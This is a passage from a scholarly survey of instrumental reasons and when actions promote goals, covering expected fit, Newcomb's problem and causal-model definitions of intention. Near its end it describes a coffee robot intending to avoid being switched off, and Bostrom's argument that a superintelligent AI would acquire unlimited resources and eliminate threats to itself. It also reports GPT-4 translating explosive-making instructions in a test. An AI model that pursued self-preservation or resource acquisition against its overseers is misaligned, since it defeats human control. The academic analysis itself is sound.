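The third reply, which doesn't depend on any intuition about the pill, is that Agatha may have a reason to take it even if something always outweighs that reason. Reasons could be ranked like words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. A reason based on an impossible desire would then make a difference only when her other reasons were evenly balanced. So Lin's conclusion doesn't follow from his judgement about the case. Sharadin and Dellsén also find such a ranking attractive in itself, because they think satisfying an impossible desire should be the last thing anyone tries to do.

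But this reply weakens the original argument. Agatha seemed to have a fairly substantial reason to take the pill, and the woman who wants to live forever seems to have a very good reason to take hers. If impossible desires provide only tie-breaking reasons, most of each woman's reason must come from something else, most obviously the neighbouring desire.

DiPaolo and Behrends's objection and Sharadin and Dellsén's third reply are both points of logic. Neither shows whether an impossible desire gives an agent any reason if she has none of the neighbouring desires. On that question, both sides have only their judgements about cases. These are hard to trust because it is hard to imagine someone who has the ascetic desire but no view about what would be second best. If Agatha cares how many of her desires are satisfied, given that the number can't be zero, she has a reason to take the stronger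 pill, but it is natural to say that she also has the neighbouring desire. If she doesn't care, it is hard to see what reason she has to take it.

Sharadin and Dellsén could say that caring about the number is part of the ascetic desire, not a further desire. DiPaolo and Behrends mention an alternative from Finlay, who treats similar cases as involving several separate ends on a scale of preference. Agatha would then have one end of having at most ten desires satisfied, another of having at most nine, and so on. The pill could make these ends more likely even though the last one, having none satisfied, is impossible. Both descriptions imply that she should take the stronger pill. They also give the same result if she doesn't care about the number, provided fit depends on what the agent cares about, as Sharadin and Dellsén are inclined to think. In that case the stronger pill doesn't improve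 fit, and there are no intermediate ends for it to promote.

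## Combining fit and probability

Filling the tank promotes getting to the State Fair by making it more likely. If Sharadin is right about goals out of reach, other actions promote a goal only by bringing the world closer to what the agent wants. In 2014 he concluded that either is enough. Sharadin and Dellsén later restated this either-or account in contrastive form:

φ-ing rather than ψ-ing promotes G if and only if wφ ≻ wψ or pr(G | φ) > pr(G | ψ).

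As before, wφ is the closest world where the agent does φ, wψ is the closest world where the agent does ψ, and ≻ means "fits the goal strictly better than".

### Two bad trades

If Julie bets four of her five bars on a small chance of winning five more, she will almost certainly end up with one. Yet on the either-or account the bet promotes her goal of having six, because it makes having six more likely. Sharadin acknowledged from the start that this can seem perverse. He answered that promoting something means moving it forward, as when we promote a cause, an employee or a pawn in chess, and that a goal can move forward in two independent respects, so one action can advance it in one respect and set it back in the other. He considered this an advantage, because it distinguishes two kinds of reasons that a desire can give us, which we can then weigh against each other.

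In his paper with Dellsén he gave up this defence. Their example is Annie, who wants 100 chocolate bars and has no way of getting chocolate except through the following trades:

- **Trading her bars.** Annie has 49 bars. She can swap them all for one of the 100 tickets in a fair lottery with a prize of 100 bars.
- **Trading her tickets.** Annie has no bars, but she holds 49 of the 100 tickets. She can swap them all for a single bar.

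Both trades look like terrible ideas, but trading her bars raises her chance of having 100 from 0 to .01, so it promotes her goal by making success more likely. Trading her tickets leaves her with one bar. In the closest world where she keeps them, which Sharadin and Dellsén take to be one where she loses, she has none, so this trade promotes her goal by improving fit. They call this result absurd, since an action can promote a goal through an arbitrarily small gain in one respect despite an arbitrarily large loss in the other.

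The account also implies that refusing each trade promotes her goal. If Annie keeps her bars, she has 49, which fits her goal better than the zero she would most probably have after trading. Given promotionalism, she then has a reason to trade rather than keep the bars, and also a reason to do the opposite. Sharadin's original defence allows for this, because it treats these as reasons of two kinds. But to decide, Annie still needs to know which reason is stronger.

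The either-or account can't tell her, because it has no measure of degree. A purely probabilistic account can use the difference between two chances of success, but the either-or account would have to combine gains in probability with gains in fit. Suppose we gave fit a weight of w and probability a weight of 1 − w, and scored Annie's 49 bars as a fit of .49. In the closest world where she trades them she loses the lottery, so the trade would score

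−.49 × w + .01 × (1 − w),

which is negative if w is above .02 and positive if it is below. Sharadin and Dellsén object that there are infinitely many such weightings, that nothing in the account favours one of them, and that our intuitions are too imprecise to pick one out. Simply multiplying fit by the probability of success won't work either. As Sharadin had already noted, the product would be 0 for every goal that the agent has no chance of achieving, however much closer she came to it.

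### Expected fit

Sharadin and Dellsén propose combining fit and probability in a single measure, rather than treating the probability of success separately. They measure how well each possible outcome of an action fits the goal, then take the average, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Decision theorists calculate expected utility in the same way, using how good each outcome is for the agent instead of how well it fits a goal.

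An outcome here is a set of possible worlds that all fit the goal equally well. The function F gives each outcome o a number from 0 to 1. An outcome that completely frustrates the goal gets 0, one that completely satisfies it gets 1, and a better-fitting outcome always gets a higher number than a worse-fitting one. Roughly, F measures what proportion of the goal the agent has achieved. The expected fit of an action is then

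EF(φ) = Σ pr(o | φ) × F(o),

where Σ means that we add up the results for all the possible outcomes. Their criterion is:

φ-ing rather than ψ-ing promotes G if and only if EF(φ) > EF(ψ).

The degree to which it does so is the difference, EF(φ) − EF(ψ).

Take Bart, who also wants 100 bars and has a dollar to spend. Let the fit of having n bars be n/100. If he buys nothing, his expected fit is 0. If he buys one bar, it is .01. If he buys one of the 100 lottery tickets instead, it is

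.01 × 1 + .99 × 0 = .01.

Compared with buying nothing, buying the bar and buying the ticket both promote his goal, and on this measure they promote it equally. This holds even though the bar gives him no chance of getting 100 bars and the ticket will probably leave him with none. If he could buy ten bars for his dollar, doing so would give him an expected fit of .1 and, compared with buying nothing, would promote his goal ten times as much as buying one bar.

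Expected fit also handles several cases that were awkward for the fit criterion. If two people buy tickets for the same draw, they promote their goals equally, even though only one wins. Packing a spare tyre promotes getting to the Fair because there might be a puncture, even if none occurs. And since the calculation covers all possible outcomes, it doesn't require a single closest world.

Expected fit must still be compared with that of a named alternative. Sharadin and Dellsén point out that if promotion meant causing expected fit to rise over time, Bertie's marathon would again be a problem. Bertie could be so conscientious that his expected fit is already high before he starts training, and training sporadically would lower it.

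As with probabilities, they leave open whether to measure degree by the difference or the ratio. They also mention the logarithm of the ratio, and note that these options mirror rival measures of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Bart's case gives some reason to prefer the difference. His expected fit if he buys nothing is 0, and we can't divide by 0, so we can't use the ratio to compare how much better ten bars are than one when the alternative is nothing. The difference is still defined, and differences also add up. Ten bars rather than one promotes his goal by .09, one rather than none by .01, and ten rather than none by the sum, .1.

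### How much the measure matters

If fit is n/100, both of Annie's trades set her goal back, because each lowers her expected fit by .48. Keeping her 49 bars gives an expected fit of .49, and trading them for a ticket gives .01 × 1 + .99 × 0 = .01. Keeping her 49 tickets gives .49 × 1 + .51 × 0 = .49, and trading them for a bar gives .01.

But as with the books in the flooded cellar, ranking the outcomes by fit doesn't determine how their averages compare. Raising n/100 to any positive power keeps the outcomes in the same order, but some powers change whether the action counts as promoting the goal.

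| Fit of having n bars | Keep 49 bars | Trade them for a ticket | Keep 49 tickets | Trade them for a bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n/100 | .49 | .01 | .49 | .01 |
| (n/100)^7 | .007 | .01 | .49 | almost 0 |
| (n/100)^0.1 | .93 | .01 | .49 | .63 |

If the exponent is 7, then 49 bars score so low that trading them promotes Annie's goal. If it is 0.1, a single bar scores .63, so trading her tickets promotes the goal.

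Sharadin and Dellsén accept that the verdict depends on the measure, but they think a measure would have to be very odd for either trade to promote Annie's goal. Having no bars scores 0 and having 100 scores 1, so trading her bars promotes her goal only if 49 bars score less than .01. Trading her tickets promotes it only if one bar scores more than .49. Annie's measure could be like that, but they think its oddness explains why we find the trades absurd.

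If the measure is a power of n/100, it has to be fairly extreme. Trading her bars promotes Annie's goal only if the power is above about 6.5, and trading her tickets only if it is below about .15. But someone could easily have such a measure. Suppose Annie has to hand out 100 bars at a school party and will cancel it if she is even one short. Then 49 bars are nearly useless, and she should take the lottery ticket. Or suppose she is snowed in and wants 100 bars to last the winter, but will starve this week without at least one. Then she should take the single bar. The trades make sense in these situations, so it is a strength of the account that it can count them as promoting her goal.

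So the trades are absurd only if we assume that Annie is an ordinary chocolate lover to whom each bar matters about equally. The either-or account still faces the objection, because it counts both trades as promoting her goal whatever she is like. But we can't use expected fit to judge whether an action promotes a goal until we know much more than the goal's content and how outcomes rank in satisfying it.

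Suppose now that only complete success counts, so that F is 1 if Annie has her 100 bars and 0 if she has any fewer. Then

EF(φ) = pr(G | φ) × 1 + (1 − pr(G | φ)) × 0 = pr(G | φ).

Expected fit then equals the probability of success, and Sharadin and Dellsén's criterion becomes the contrastive probabilistic one. The verdicts about Debbie's buttons stay the same, as do those about Bertie if all he wants is to finish. Measuring fit by a high power of n/100 comes close to this case, because the higher the power, the lower the fit when Annie gets fewer than 100 bars.

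The probabilistic criterion therefore also implies that trading her bars promotes Annie's goal, since .01 is greater than 0. Anyone who thinks the trade sets her goal back must count having 49 bars as partly achieving it. A defender of the probabilistic criterion could reply that the trade promotes having 100 bars, and that her reason to refuse comes from a separate desire to have plenty of chocolate. DiPaolo and Behrends made the same kind of suggestion about Julie's chocolate. The dispute is then about whether Annie has one goal that she can partly achieve or several goals that she can only achieve or miss. Both descriptions can imply that she should keep her bars.

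### When nothing scores 1

F gives 1 to an outcome that completely satisfies the goal, but some goals, such as Agatha's ascetic desire, have no such outcome. Suppose she has 100 desires, of which 30 will be satisfied if she takes the placebo and 10 if she takes the pill. If F is the proportion of her desires that go unsatisfied, the fit is .7 with the placebo and .9 with the pill. Taking the pill rather than the placebo therefore still promotes her goal by .2.

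Where we set the top of this scale affects only comparisons between Agatha's goal and other goals. The choice may be arbitrary, because no outcome completely satisfies her and so none has to be at the top. If we halved all her scores, so that the pill gave .45 and the placebo .35, all her expected fits would halve too. The pill would still come out ahead, and a pill that promoted her goal twice as much as another would still do so.

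The desire to live forever is harder to score. If F were the proportion achieved, every finite life would score 0, because it is an infinitely small part of an endless one, and a pill that added a thousand years wouldn't promote the goal. We could instead use a measure that approaches 1 as the years increase, such as n/(n + 10) or n/(n + 1000), where n is the number of years a woman has left. If she has 40 years left and a pill is certain to add 1000, taking it promotes her goal on both measures.

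Suppose the pill is dangerous and has an even chance of adding the thousand years or killing her at once. If we measure fit by n/(n + 10), refusing the pill gives an expected fit of .8 and taking it gives about .5. If we use n/(n + 1000), refusing gives about .04 and taking it gives about .25. Taking the pill therefore sets her goal back on the first measure and promotes it on the second. With chocolate, we could start from n/100 and call measures peculiar if they were very different from it, but here there is no obvious starting point.

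Goals that don't involve quantities are difficult to score. We can agree that a brother who answers his sister's letters has come closer to forgiving her, but it is harder to decide whether he is a third or half of the way there. Assigning numbers also means comparing cases that the ordering leaves unranked. Sia's two sand counts, one longer and one more accurate, may be incomparable, but once we score them, one must score higher or they must tie.

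### Fit and utility

The measures that favoured Annie's trades made sense only given what she needed the chocolate for. Sharadin and Dellsén accept this, since they are inclined to let fit vary with how much an agent cares about each stage of getting what she wants. But if fit varies in this way, it may be no different from utility.

Decision theorists often measure utility by asking which gambles a person would accept. Suppose Annie would swap 49 chocolate bars for a chance at 100 (and otherwise nothing) only if that chance were better than .6. If we set the utility of no bars at 0 and of 100 bars at 1, then the utility of 49 bars is .6. If we measured fit in the same way, a trade would promote her goal exactly when she preferred it, considering only chocolate. Saying that a trade sets her goal back would then mean only that she prefers to refuse it, so it couldn't explain why she should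 refuse. For expected fit to explain her reasons, we need another way to measure how well 49 bars fit her goal, and Sharadin and Dellsén don't provide one.

They say that if fit is instead the same for everyone with the same desire in the same situation, their argument restricts which measures are plausible and shows that a closer match with what the agent wants sometimes brings diminishing returns in fit. Diminishing returns would explain why Annie shouldn't trade her bars, because if each bar adds less than the one before, 49 bars must score more than .49. But they don't explain why she shouldn't trade her tickets. The power of 0.1 favours that trade because returns diminish so fast after the first bar, so a plausible measure would have to limit how quickly they diminish.

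Even if fit depends on what the agent cares about, it differs from utility in two ways. Utility covers everything that matters to her, while fit concerns a single goal, so Annie's expected fit for chocolate leaves out its effect on her teeth. And because every scale stops at 1, fit doesn't record how important a goal is. Suppose Annie needs an operation, and a better surgeon would raise her chance of surviving from .5 to .6. If surviving is all or nothing, choosing the better surgeon promotes that goal by .1, as much as getting ten chocolate bars promotes her other goal. But she clearly has a much stronger reason to choose the surgeon, so the strength of a reason must also depend on how much she wants the outcome. This is compatible with Sharadin and Dellsén's view that a reason's strength depends only partly on the degree of promotion.

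### Which probabilities to use

The formula for expected fit uses pr(o | φ), the probability of an outcome given that the agent does φ, so the action counts as evidence about the outcome whether or not it affects it. The alternative is to use the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent did φ, usually written pr(φ □→ o). Sharadin and Dellsén use the evidential version for simplicity but don't commit to it. They expect the choice to depend on the same considerations as the choice between evidential and causal decision theory, which give different answers to Newcomb's problem.

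In the standard version of the puzzle, you can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one containing $1000. Someone has already predicted your choice, and put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected you to take only that one, or left it empty if she expected you to take both. Suppose her predictions are right 99% of the time, and your goal is to get at least a million dollars. On the evidential version, taking only the closed box gives an expected fit of .99 and taking both gives .01, so taking only the closed box promotes your goal. On the causal version it doesn't, because your choice can't change whether the money is in the box.

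People disagree about Newcomb's problem, but a simpler case favours the causal version. On the evidential version, when the football fan who wears her scarf only after a win puts it on today, she promotes her team's having won yesterday. Dellsén (2025), in *Promoting Scientific Progress*, defines promoting scientific progress as increasing expected progress, and now prefers causal probabilities. A reviewer persuaded him with cases where an event is correlated with later progress only because something else causes both. Suppose that donors who buy a laboratory better microscopes usually buy it a coffee machine too. The donation would then promote discoveries, while the new coffee machine would just be good evidence that they are on the way.

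Dellsén's account also shows how easily a baseline can return. An event E promotes progress, on his view, to the extent that

Σ ρ(D) × pr(E □→ D) exceeds Σ ρ(D) × pr(D),

where each D is a way science might develop afterwards and ρ(D) is the amount of progress in it. In words, Dellsén compares expected progress given the event with what it would have been "otherwise". But the second sum is a forecast, so it already allows for the possibility that the event will happen. Suppose an experiment will bring 10 units of expected progress if scientists run it and 2 if they don't, and there is a .9 chance that they will. The forecast is then .9 × 10 + .1 × 2 = 9.2, and running the experiment promotes progress by only .8. If they were certain to run it, it wouldn't promote progress at all. This is the difficulty that Bertie and Debbie raised for Lin, and naming an alternative, such as not running the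 experiment, would avoid it.

The probabilities can also be either objective chances or degrees of confidence. Sharadin and Dellsén match objective chances with objective reasons, which in fact count in favour of an action, and degrees of confidence with subjective reasons, which count in favour of it from the agent's point of view. They take no position on which of these reasons are genuine.

On Dellsén's account, chances determine whether something promotes progress, while a scientist's own confidence determines whether it is rational for her to expect that it will. The chances and her confidence can differ. European naturalists in the seventeenth century had seen only white swans, and could reasonably have expected further observations at home to bring them closer to the truth. But those observations supported the false theory that all swans are white, so they promoted progress less than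 the naturalists could have hoped, or not at all. Dellsén argues that scientists deciding what to do can rely only on their own confidence, since they may have no idea what the chances are.

Whether the probabilities are chances or degrees of confidence also affects how much expected fit improves on the fit criterion. In a lottery with a draw still to come, every ticket has the same chance, so everyone who buys one promotes the goal of winning. But suppose two people buy scratch cards, and only one card is a winner. The printer settled which one weeks ago, so on the usual understanding of chance, one card has a chance of 1 and the other a chance of 0. If the probabilities are chances, only one buyer promoted his goal, which is the same result that counted against the fit criterion. If they are degrees of confidence, both buyers did, because neither could tell the cards apart.

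## Definitions of instrumental action from causal models of agents

The criteria so far concern whether an action promotes a goal. Computer scientists who study artificial agents have asked instead which outcomes an agent is acting to bring about. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, answer this question with structural causal models. Their tests also compare an action with alternatives, but passing them is neither necessary nor sufficient for promoting the goal.

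### A model with one decision

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of the variables that directly influence it. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance. The simplest model of this has three variables:

- D, his decision, is 1 if he lights the fire and 0 if he doesn't.
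- I, an intermediate variable, is 1 if the insurer pays and 0 if it doesn't.
- U, his utility, measures how good the result is for him.

Suppose the insurer pays whenever Bob lights the fire, the payment is worth 10 to him, and the garage is worth 3. Then

I = D and U = 10 × I − 3 × D.

Lighting the fire gives Bob a utility of 7, and not lighting it gives him 0. If the outcome depends on chance, such as whether lightning strikes or the insurer becomes suspicious, the model includes background variables with probabilities, and Bob compares expected utilities.

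The model is causal because it has a rule for interventions. To find what would happen if something else guaranteed the payment, we replace the equation I = D with I = 1 and keep the other equation unchanged. If Bob then doesn't light the fire, he has both the money and the garage, and his utility is 10. We couldn't get this answer by conditioning on a payment without a fire, because that combination has probability 0 in the original model.

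### Having no further need to act

For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent acts to affect a variable if she would no longer need to act once the variable had the value that her action gives it. Let a be her action and REF(a) a reference set of other actions she could have done. She intends to affect a variable if it belongs to some set of variables O such that

EU(a) ≤ the highest EU(a′ with O fixed as a would leave it), for a′ in REF(a),

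and no smaller set contained in O, including the empty set, also satisfies the inequality. EU is expected utility, calculated from her own beliefs.

To see how this treats means and side effects, let F be 1 if the garage burns, and let C be 1 if the fire also destroys Alice's car, which Bob regrets slightly. The equations are now

F = D, I = F, C = F and U = 10 × I − 3 × F − C.

Lighting the fire gives Bob 6. His only alternative is not to light it, and the table shows how good not lighting it would be if something else guaranteed various results of the fire.

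| What something else guarantees | Utility of not lighting the fire | At least 6? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | no |
| The loss of the car | −1 | no |
| The burning of the garage | 6 | yes |
| The payment | 10 | yes |
| The payment and the loss of the car | 9 | yes, but the payment is enough |

Bob therefore intends to affect whether the garage burns, which is his means, and whether the insurer pays. He doesn't intend to affect the car, because guaranteeing its loss gives him no reason to put the matches away, and guaranteeing it along with the payment gives him no more reason than guaranteeing the payment alone.

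A further definition identifies which value the agent intends the variable to have. She must think her action might produce that value, and no other value it might produce can have a higher expected utility. For example, a doctor who performs a dangerous cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but she intends only to cure the patient, even though the patient might die.

Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies the definition to a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. Under the definition, he intends the payout but not the deaths of the passengers. Criminal law doesn't excuse him for lacking that intent, so Ashton adds a definition of oblique intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain given the action, or almost certain given that the agent gets what he intends. The deaths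 count under the second clause even if the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, because the insurer won't pay unless it does. The loss of Alice's car would also count as obliquely intended.

Ashton also objects that the definition requires utilities for combinations of events that can't occur, such as the 10 in the table for a payout without an explosion. Bob's utility is easy to assign here because insurers make mistakes, but it can be hard to say how much someone would value an effect without its cause.

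The choice of variables can also affect the answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who will get good grades, and therefore a job, if she studies. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each add 10, so studying gives her 19. If something else guaranteed the grades, she would get the job too, and not studying would give her 20. If something guaranteed only the job, not studying would give her 10. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough to make not studying the better choice, so the definition implies that she doesn't study to get a job.

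They fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades bring, and assigning the value to it instead of to the grades. Guaranteeing either the accomplishment or the job alone now gives her 10, and guaranteeing both gives her 20, so she intends both. This answer is right, but it depends on a variable that makes no difference to what she does or what happens to her. Ward and colleagues' definition also requires a smallest set, so it has the same difficulty.

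### Outcomes in particular circumstances

Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of particular outcomes, rather than variables that the agent wants to affect. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing that another action would also cause it would make that other action just as good for her. The formal definition applies to policies, which are rules for choosing what to do given what the agent observes. A policy π passes the main condition if there is an alternative policy ρ in the reference set such that

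EU(π) ≤ EU(ρ with the outcomes fixed as π would leave them, in certain settings).

A setting is a complete specification of the background variables. The outcomes and settings must again be the fewest that satisfy the condition.

Suppose lightning burns down Bob's garage on one night in ten, whatever he does. On those nights, he would get the payment anyway. If the payment were guaranteed on the other nights too, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intentionally causes the payment only on the nights without lightning. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, her decision is an actual cause of it in her own model of the world. She therefore can't intentionally cause anything she believes is beyond her influence.

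Ward and colleagues argue that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of bringing about an outcome lacks this property. In their example, an algorithm recommends videos to maximise viewing time. A user watches videos that suit her taste or are addictive, but she sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which adds even more viewing time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require the intended outcome to be the best one possible. According to Ward and colleagues, this means that the algorithm intends her to watch when she falls asleep, which it can't influence, but not when it keeps her watching with addictive videos. Under their own definition, the algorithm intends her to watch in the second case but not in the first.

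If there is no lightning, the new definition gives the same result as the old one for Bob: he intends the fire and the payment but not the loss of the car. The new definition also covers instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, operate a machine and avoid being switched off. It intends each step because it could skip that step if something else guaranteed the step's outcome. The relevant alternative is a policy that skips only that step, rather than doing nothing, since a robot with guaranteed beans would still have to make the coffee.

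Ward and colleagues relate intention to the "instrumental control incentive", which Everitt and colleagues defined earlier. An agent has this incentive over a variable if, under an optimal policy, her expected utility would change were that variable alone to respond as though she had decided differently. Bob has this incentive over the car because lighting the fire gives him a utility of 6, but would give him 7 if the car fared as it would have without a fire. He would like to control what happens to the car, although he doesn't intend to destroy it.

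Intention and control incentives both require a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to the agent's utility. This can be checked using only a diagram of the model, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. If Bob didn't care about the car, there would be no such path, so he couldn't intend its loss. He does care, so there is a path, and we need the model's numbers to tell that he doesn't intend the loss.

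### Tests on trained systems

We usually can't inspect an artificial agent's beliefs or utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when something else guarantees the outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent chooses an optimal policy under every intervention on its environment and departs from the alternative policy only when doing so is strictly better.

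Their 2024 paper applies this to earlier experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. The agent still went to the end of the level when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its policy. Another agent had trained with coins in various places. It stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

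They also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They asked it whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin, and its reply was to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, the reply was to chew aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It stopped giving hints once the user said the word but continued if the user said "apple" instead. When the prompt stated that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey" and then changed its approach.

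One result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4, so the refusal isn't good evidence that GPT-4 intended to teach him.

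This is a general problem with testing language models this way, because a prompt can't guarantee an outcome without also giving the model new information. Moving a coin is a cleaner intervention. The GPT-4 tests are also demonstrations based on individual exchanges, and Ward and colleagues count any change in a reply's meaning as a change of policy.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists the definition among recent contributions but describes agreement on a formal definition of intention in AI as an open problem. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies a definition from Ward and colleagues to the design of systems. On this approach, an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason an algorithm has the structure it has. That seems to move the question from what the system acts for to what its designers built it for.

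### Acting for a goal without promoting it, and the reverse

Both papers discuss a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis wants to kill his uncle and is driving to his house to do it. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Hitting the pedestrian promoted Louis's goal by any criterion that compares the actual chances of the uncle dying if Louis hits him and if Louis drives safely past. But Louis didn't hit him in order to kill his uncle, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

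Conversely, the man with the leaky umbrella acts to stay dry without promoting that goal. He acts this way because, in his model of the world, the umbrella keeps the rain off. Similarly, Julie, who doesn't know about Black, presses her button to get what she wants, whether or not pressing it promotes her goal.

Intending an outcome and promoting a goal can also differ when the agent's beliefs are true. Suppose Bob dislikes Alice, would enjoy the loss of her car, and knows that the fire will destroy it. If this pleasure is worth 1 to him, lighting the fire gives him 10 − 3 + 1 = 8. With the payment guaranteed, not lighting it would give him 10, so the payment is enough by itself and he still doesn't intend to destroy the car. But by lighting the fire, he knowingly promotes his goal of seeing the car destroyed.

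If the pleasure were worth 5, lighting the fire would give him 12. Guaranteeing the payment would no longer be enough to stop him, and he would intend both results. This is true whenever the pleasure is worth more than 3, the value of the garage, because he would then burn the garage for the sake of the car even if he already had the money. This seems a sensible account of what he acts for, but it would be a poor account of promotion, because how much he values his garage doesn't affect whether the fire advances his goal of seeing the car destroyed.

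Promotionalism needs the relation that doesn't depend on the agent's purpose, because people often have reasons they don't act on. The loss of the car gives Bob an instrumental reason, however bad, to light the fire. The causal definitions are more useful for explaining his behaviour or predicting what he would do if the insurer paid him in advance.

### Reference sets and baselines

The reference set partly serves the same purpose as the philosophers' baselines, but each alternative in it must be worse than the action as things stand and no longer worse once something else guarantees the outcome.

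Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the example of a man choosing between two jobs to show how the choice of reference set matters. Both jobs pay $1,000, but the first would impress his girlfriend and the second would please his parents. He values the money at 5, impressing his girlfriend at 3, pleasing his parents at 2 and working at −1. He takes the first job, which gives him a total of 7. If the reference set contains only having no job, which gives him 0, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because guaranteeing either alone would give him less than 7. If the set contains only the second job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend.

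Sharadin and Dellsén's contrastive criterion draws the same distinctions. Taking the first job rather than no job promotes his earning $1,000, but taking it rather than the second job doesn't. The main difference is that contrastivists name the alternative in the claim itself, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let whoever builds the model choose it. They suggest including a default action, which is often doing nothing and sometimes what society expects of the agent. They note that the default can't be the only alternative if the agent takes the default action herself. The case of Austin, who gets what he wants by doing nothing, raised this difficulty for Schroeder.

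Debbie's buttons are a problem here as well. Suppose the reference set for pressing A contains both B, which also works, and C, which doesn't. Pressing B is already as good as pressing A, even with no outcomes guaranteed, so Debbie doesn't intend to affect anything by pressing A. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can avoid this by leaving B out of the set. Ward and colleagues require only that some alternative satisfies their main condition, and if we look for the fewest outcomes relative to that alternative, the comparison with C is enough. Their recommender example seems to work only on this reading, because recommending videos that suit the user's taste works as well for the algorithm as recommending addictive ones. Their definition then resembles Elson's criterion, on which an action promotes a goal if at least one available alternative would do worse.

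Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blame is even closer to Elson's account. An agent is blameworthy to some degree for an outcome if some other available action would have made it less likely, though the degree is lower if that action would have been more burdensome for her. For praise, they compare the action only with the default, because otherwise a man who could have shot his neighbour would be fully praiseworthy for the neighbour's survival just by doing nothing. Elson's use of the blame rule seems to make reasons too easy to come by, but the rule seems natural for blame, where we want to know whether the agent could have done better.

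### Past experience and later choices

van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci (2022), in *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments*, rely on experience instead of utilities. On their definition, a type of action is an instrument for a result, for a given agent at a given moment, if it has led to the result for her at least once before and she expects it to do so in the immediate future. It is an excellent instrument if it has always led to the result. It is better than another instrument if it has been more successful. Using a knife is an instrument for opening parcels for someone who has opened one that way and expects it to work again.

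This defines what an agent may reasonably judge to be useful, and new experience can overturn that judgement. It doesn't cover methods that nobody has tried, which van Berkel and colleagues recognise, leaving advice and theoretical knowledge for future work. It also doesn't compare the action with an alternative, so a woman's scratching her ear counts as useful for making 7 prime if 7 has been prime every time she has done it and she expects this to continue. In a note on their formal account of what an agent would or could bring about, van Berkel and colleagues mention an optional condition that the result might fail to occur. This would exclude the prime number example but not Debbie's success, provided that Debbie could have pressed C.

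All these comparisons also depend on what the agent does next. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make this explicit while discussing when an action would be useful to an AI system. Let π_a be the policy of doing a and then following a specified continuation rule, and π_b the policy of doing b and then following the same rule. If the only aim is to achieve G, the comparison favours a over b when

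pr(G | π_a) > pr(G | π_b).

They calculate these probabilities from a causal model of the agent's choices, so a correlation between doing a and success isn't enough. They add that the inequality shows only that a is better than b, not that a is the best action. They treat whether a trained system would act on this incentive as a separate question.

*Intrinsic-Extrinsic Coupling in Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes action values that depend on a later policy as standard in sequential decision theory. It also points out that the same policy can produce different behaviour after different actions, because it can respond to the circumstances each action creates.

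Whether an action promotes a goal can depend on the choice of rule. Filling the tank makes Sharadin more likely to get to the State Fair if his rule is to drive there whenever he has petrol, but not if his rule is to stay in bed, because then his chance is 0 either way. Another option is to assume that the agent will choose well later, as *Unintended Consequences* (2026) does in a model where actions also provide information. On that assumption, filling the tank promotes his going to the Fair even if he will stay in bed.

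In the philosophers' probabilistic criteria, pr(G | φ) depends on an implicit assumption about the agent's later choices. Elson didn't want an agent's reasons to depend on how likely she is to do the action, but they can still depend on how likely she is to follow it up. If that is also a mistake, we should assume that she will make the best later choices she can. If it isn't, the lazy man has no instrumental reason to fill his tank for the sake of the Fair. Assuming a fixed rule for later choices is also awkward when the action changes how the agent will choose, as when she takes a drug that gives her a different goal.

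## Whether acquiring resources or preserving goals promotes almost any goal

Sharadin imagines a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of the person who presses it. If promotionalism is true, anyone with a goal left to achieve would have an instrumental reason to press it, and we could know this without knowing what anyone wanted. Following Nick Bostrom, he calls such a reason convergent, because agents with almost any goals have it.

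Philosophers have often appealed to reasons that people have whatever their goals are, usually to reach a welcome conclusion. On one common reading, Immanuel Kant argued that we have reason to help each other because anyone with limited powers will sometimes need help, whatever she is trying to do. John Rawls based his principles of justice partly on the claim that people want certain all-purpose goods whatever else they want. Schroeder hoped to explain moral reasons by finding actions that promote the goals of anyone who performs them.

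In 2012 Bostrom argued that a superintelligent system would in many situations have a convergent reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if it could, to eliminate threats to itself. He also holds the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If that is right, we can't count on a highly intelligent system to want what people want, which makes it much more worrying that the system would often have this convergent reason whatever its final goal.

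### The premise about promotion

Sharadin's reconstruction of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes one of an agent's goals, the agent has an instrumental reason to do it.
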